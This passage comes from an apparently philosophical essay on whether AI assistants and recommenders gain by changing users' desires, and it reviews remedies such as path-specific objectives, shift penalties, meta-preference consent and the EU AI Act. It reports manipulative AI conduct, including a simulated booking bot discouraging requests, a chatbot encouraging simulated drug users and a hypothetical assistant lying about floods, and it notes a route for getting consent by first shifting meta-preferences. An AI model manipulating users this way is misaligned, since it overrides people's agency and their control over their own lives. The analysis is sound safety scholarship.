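The assistant would have gained very little if Dana's wish came back the next day, but changes in opinion seem to last longer than that. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that argued in its favour. This shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of the shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found experimentally that a chatbot reduced polarization over immigration and the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effect persisted for a month.

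A month is short compared with the years Dana has spent hoping to live by the sea. The mathematical result that a far-sighted system will always change people applied to permanent changes, and these experiments can't show that any change is permanent. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory, so at least some changes are reversible. But an assistant that talked to Dana every day wouldn't need a permanent effect if it could keep renewing a temporary one.

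*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen their views didn't make them more confident. If the same were true of desires, a frustration minimizer, which gains by weakening desires, would have an easier task than a satisfaction maximizer, which gains by strengthening them.

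This is speculative, since people can become less sure that a policy is right without wanting it less. The pattern also may not hold for people who haven't made up their minds. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory, and the models they used could raise belief as well as lower it.

### Whether companies gain by removing desires or creating them

Most commercial objectives seem to favour creating or redirecting desires over removing them. A recommender gets engagement only if people want something it can show them. In the 2022 simulation, the system that planned ahead shifted users' tastes but had no incentive to eliminate them, because a user with no preferences would have given it no engagement. Similarly, a company that sells AI companionship gains if its chatbot makes people want more AI companionship.

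Engagement also doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. Franklin and colleagues report that many platforms have stopped relying on users' ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. Suppose Dana spends her evenings looking at seaside houses she can't afford. The owner of a property website that earns money from her visits benefits as long as she keeps longing for one, and would lose her if she moved to the coast or stopped caring. The owner therefore has an incentive to keep her frustrated, which an antifrustrationist would consider worse than either outcome.

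The limited evidence on commercial systems therefore supports worries about implanted desires more than worries about extinguished ones. Companies already have more reason to create desires, as advertisers do, than to eliminate them, and AI may help them create desires more effectively.

The exceptions are systems that lose points when people ask for something and don't get it. The simulated booking assistant was one, and it learned to discourage the request. A real company might judge its customer service chatbot by how few complaints remain open. If a customer wants a refund that the company would rather not pay, the chatbot could close the complaint by persuading her that she doesn't want the money back. The chatbot's objective would be much closer to that of Dana's assistant than a social media feed's is, even though nobody at the company had set out to minimize frustration.

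## Objectives and rules meant to stop AI from changing people's desires

A company that didn't want its chatbot to talk customers out of their refunds could change the chatbot's objective so that it gets no reward for changing a customer's mind, or keep the objective and forbid certain methods. Researchers have worked mostly on objectives. Carroll and colleagues compared eight of them and found that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

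### Judging by the desires a person started with

The simplest remedy is to record what Dana wants on the first day and judge everything the assistant does by that record. The assistant then gains nothing by removing her wishes for the sea and for Portuguese, because both stay on the record. With a budget of 5 units, it would teach her Portuguese. This resembles the philosophical view that counts only a person's present desires, though here "present" means the moment the company switches the assistant on.

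The lasting count protects those two wishes in the same way, but it also includes desires that Dana acquires later, which the fixed record leaves out. Under the fixed record, the assistant therefore has no reason to keep her away from the harbour, where she might start longing for a boat. But if she does, and a cheap boat comes up for sale, it has no reason to tell her. And if she makes friends inland and decides to stay, it will keep looking for a house by the sea.

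Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a man wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It would then encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. A system may also work to prevent change. If a company records Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist and he later loses interest, the system's best plan is to convert him back. Updating the record now and then may not help, because by the next update Bob will be asking for more conspiracy theories.

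A fixed record of a person's desires can give a system a reason to do things that change them. In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation of a story by Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it, and he would come to hate being one. An assistant that went by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he disliked it. The assistant would gain nothing from his change of heart, which would be a side effect of the best plan for fulfilling that ambition.

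### Ignoring the benefits of changed desires

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a remedy that doesn't tie people to the desires they started with. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how we want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are one of their main examples. A path-specific objective gives a system credit for the effects of its actions, except those that come about through changes to the delicate part.

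Let *F*(*w*, *d*) be the frustration of a person with desires *d* in circumstances *w*. Suppose that an action would lead to circumstances *w*₁ and desires *d*₁, and that a default action, such as doing nothing, would leave the person with desires *d*₀. An ordinary frustration minimizer looks for the action with the lowest *F*(*w*₁, *d*₁), while one with a path-specific objective looks for the action with the lowest *F*(*w*₁, *d*₀). The path-specific objective evaluates the circumstances an action would bring about using the desires the person would have had under the default action.

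If the assistant extinguishes Dana's two frustrated wishes, her frustration score is still at least 5, because her circumstances stay the same and *d*₀ still contains both wishes. If it teaches her Portuguese, the score falls to 3. A control incentive requires that Dana's changed desires affect the assistant's score, and under this calculation they don't. The calculation also removes the incentive to keep her away from the harbour, because if she would have gone there by default, her longing for a boat counts whether she goes or not.

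The default can also reflect changes that the system didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues simulated an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, but it will take the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident. Similarly, Dana's assistant wouldn't try to end her wish for the sea, but it would stop looking at houses if she lost the wish on her own.

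Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation describes remedies of this kind as hiding an incentive rather than removing it. The system plans as if it had no effect on Dana's desires, so it neither exploits that effect nor takes care to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it.

The paper's own test used a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

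Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate and estimate what Dana would have wanted by default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't establish the effects their method depends on beyond a single step, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. Simulating a recommender's users is already difficult, and simulating years of Dana's life would be much harder.

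### Planning less far ahead

A short horizon kept Dana's assistant from changing her desires when that took a month, but it would also give the assistant no reason to begin a two-year search for a house. Fulfilling a desire often takes longer than arguing against it, so an assistant with a short horizon may have no reason to help fulfill a desire but still have reason to talk the user out of it, as happened with the simulated booking chatbot.

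Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is really short-sighted. They also point out that short-sighted systems are less capable, which gives companies a reason to abandon this remedy.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

Another approach is to let the system plan ahead but penalize it for the changes it causes in users' desires. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tested this on simulated users. The penalized recommenders had to do well by the three standards in the table, which had equal weight.

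| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% for the recommender that planned ahead, but made its choices suit users by all three standards. The short-sighted recommender did worse on the two standards meant to protect users, presumably because it couldn't predict the shifts it would later be penalized for. So a short horizon can weaken such a penalty, even though both are meant to stop recommenders from changing users' desires.

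A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from users' past choices and used it to train another penalized recommender. This recommender did almost as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But the researchers had to assume they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices, and the users were still simulated.

The results also depend on the baseline, the course of development that the designers treat as acceptable. If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, the penalty discourages even the changes that come with growing up. Random recommendations at least allow for change. The researchers chose them as a practical substitute for an ideal user who could see and consider everything on offer. The right baseline for Dana's assistant is less clear. Random remarks would be absurd, and without an assistant, Dana would still have neighbours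 and advertisers trying to influence her.

People's desires may also change for the worse without any intervention. Suppose the women in Nussbaum's village would have stopped wanting clean water if nobody had intervened. The baseline would then contain no wish for a well, so the penalty would count against a system that kept the wish alive. A path-specific objective with the same default would give a system no reason to dig the well for the women's sake, at least if they wanted clean water for itself. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that tying objectives to natural development means giving up on helping people do better than they would have anyway.

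A penalty also has to last. Suppose Dana's assistant loses 3 points for removing her wish for the sea, which has strength 3. If the penalty applies only once but the assistant avoids 3 points of frustration every month, removing the wish gives it a net gain from the second month. The penalty would have to apply every month to prevent this. That is close to the lasting count, in which the lost wish keeps adding 3 until Dana gets her house.

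### Why forbidding all influence fails

Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that forbids the system to change people's preferences at all. Under this rule, a person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the system can satisfy the rule only by doing nothing.

Almost any useful help changes what people want a little. If Dana learns Portuguese, she will probably want to visit Lisbon. If the assistant tells her what houses cost, she may start to want a smaller one. Under a strict rule against changing desires, the assistant could do neither. Or it could teach her Portuguese and then put her off Lisbon to bring her desires back to where they would have been, which is the kind of interference the rule was meant to prevent. Some people also go to a tutor or a therapist partly because they hope to care about different things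 afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule, under which a plan is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This rule would forbid extinguishing Dana's wishes, because Dana as she is now would object, but it would permit the Portuguese lessons if no possible version of Dana would mind them.

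But each possible version of a person has a veto, and people could become very different from how they are now. In Bob's case, the original Bob vetoes showing him any conspiracy theories, so the system can only leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit nothing else. They suggest that if a system has no clearly good actions, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

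### Asking people which changes they would accept

None of these rules depends on whether Dana would welcome a particular change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this objection to both path-specific objectives and shift penalties. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on so many dishes. A recommender that brought this change about would help its user, while one that protected the dislike would keep the user in a state they don't want.

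Second-order preferences are also called meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one's preferences should be from preferences about how they should change. For example, Dana might not mind if making friends inland caused her to lose interest in the sea, but she might object strongly if a drug in her tea did. A system that respected both kinds of preference could introduce her to the neighbours but couldn't drug her.

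Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user, it could ask for her consent first, much as film classification warns viewers about what they are going to see. It could also show her its estimate of what she wants and let her correct it. If Dana had been browsing seaside houses only for a friend, she could tell the assistant not to treat this as a new ambition.

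This seems the most natural remedy, but people's answers can conflict. Carroll and colleagues also imagine that Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, later asks it to order some. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or make her earlier request pointless. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This is sensible, but someone then has to weigh the two preferences against each other.

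The system may also influence the answers. Franklin and colleagues note that what people say they prefer can depend on how the question is worded, and the system asking it would have an interest in the reply. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change a person's meta-preferences first and then change her other preferences with her approval, though they don't know how easy this would be. Zinke recommended the same procedure for getting round a wish to be left alone.

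Designers could prevent this by accepting only the answers Dana gave before she met the assistant. But then lock-in would return, because she could never change her mind about which changes to her desires she would accept.

### Developers' rules for their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, whatever objective they were trained on. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It adds that if a model is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It also tells models to respect users' right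 to make decisions about their own lives, and to encourage reliance only if the person would endorse it on reflection.

These rules mainly restrict the methods a model may use, and leave open what the user ends up wanting. If Dana asks about the coast, an assistant that followed them could tell her about flood insurance, which might lead her to give up the idea, but it couldn't tell her about a flood that never happened. This avoids the main problem with banning influence.

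Rules about methods can work, as when Costello and colleagues told a model to use only accurate information. But a published rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour, especially if later training rewards something else. The chatbot that learned to encourage simulated drug users had started as a model trained to behave safely. A model can also follow the rules in each conversation and still push in one direction over many months. If Dana's assistant always mentions the damp and rarely the view, a supervisor may have to read many conversations to notice.

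### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that all these conditions must be met, but that a company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone.

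Companies that break the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* recommends reading the Act's bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The Commission also expects companies that provide general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before releasing them. *Recital 29* of the Act allows ordinary lawful advertising and some deliberate changes to people's minds, such as lawful psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent.

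The EU AI Act's ban covers distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized a draft of the Act for this in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They argued that a system could distort someone's preferences now and so cause harmful behaviour much later, when regulators might miss the connection. They wanted the Act to also prohibit purposeful and material distortion of preferences.

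The final Act still refers to behaviour, but the criticism now needs some qualification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines say the ban on subliminal techniques also covers those that influence how people form values and opinions. However, the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply.

The harm condition may be harder to meet in a case like Dana's. If her assistant lies to her about floods until she no longer wants to live by the sea, it has used a deceptive technique and changed her behaviour, since she has stopped visiting estate agents. But the guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, and Dana is healthy, cheerful and richer than if she had bought the house. A regulator might still decide that losing a long-held ambition in this way is a psychological harm, though the more completely the assistant had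 removed the ambition, the less distress there would be as evidence of it.

Regulators have had little chance to settle these questions. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. An amendment has since added two prohibited practices, which apply from 2 December according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. Both concern sexual images made with AI, and the wording about behaviour is unchanged.

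### What a strict frustration minimizer could accept

A negative preference utilitarian could welcome any of these remedies as a precaution. An assistant might misjudge what Dana wants, or botch the editing and leave her worse off. If people learned that their assistants could rewrite their desires, many would want to be safe from this, and that wish would be frustrated. These are good reasons for caution, but they depend on the assistant's limitations. The table is based on a hypothetical assistant that makes no mistakes and can remove any wish it would otherwise frustrate.

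| Remedy | Justified by the momentary count? | Justified by the lasting count? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by initial desires | No | Only if later desires count too |
| Path-specific objective | No | No |
| Short planning horizon | No | No |
| Penalty for shifts | No | Only for desires the person has lost |
| Counting second-order preferences | Yes, while the person has them | Yes |
| Requiring consent | No | No |

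Counting second-order preferences is the easiest to accept, because a frustration minimizer already has to do so. But it weighs Dana's wish not to be edited only by how strong that wish is. Requiring her consent goes further, because she could then refuse an edit even if it would prevent more frustration than it caused. Justifying this requires valuing her authority over her own mind. The Commission similarly bases the ban on individual autonomy and human dignity.

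A path-specific objective also includes desires that neither count covers. If the assistant keeps Dana away from the harbour, she never wants a boat, so she has no present or past wish for one to frustrate. The objective still includes the wish because she would have had it by default. The reason must be that her desires should develop without the assistant steering them for its own purposes. Shift penalties rely on a similar idea, since they apply to a change even if it frustrates nobody.

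Someone who keeps the momentary count can still install these safeguards in a system she doesn't trust, but she would have a reason to switch them off once she was confident that the system made no mistakes.
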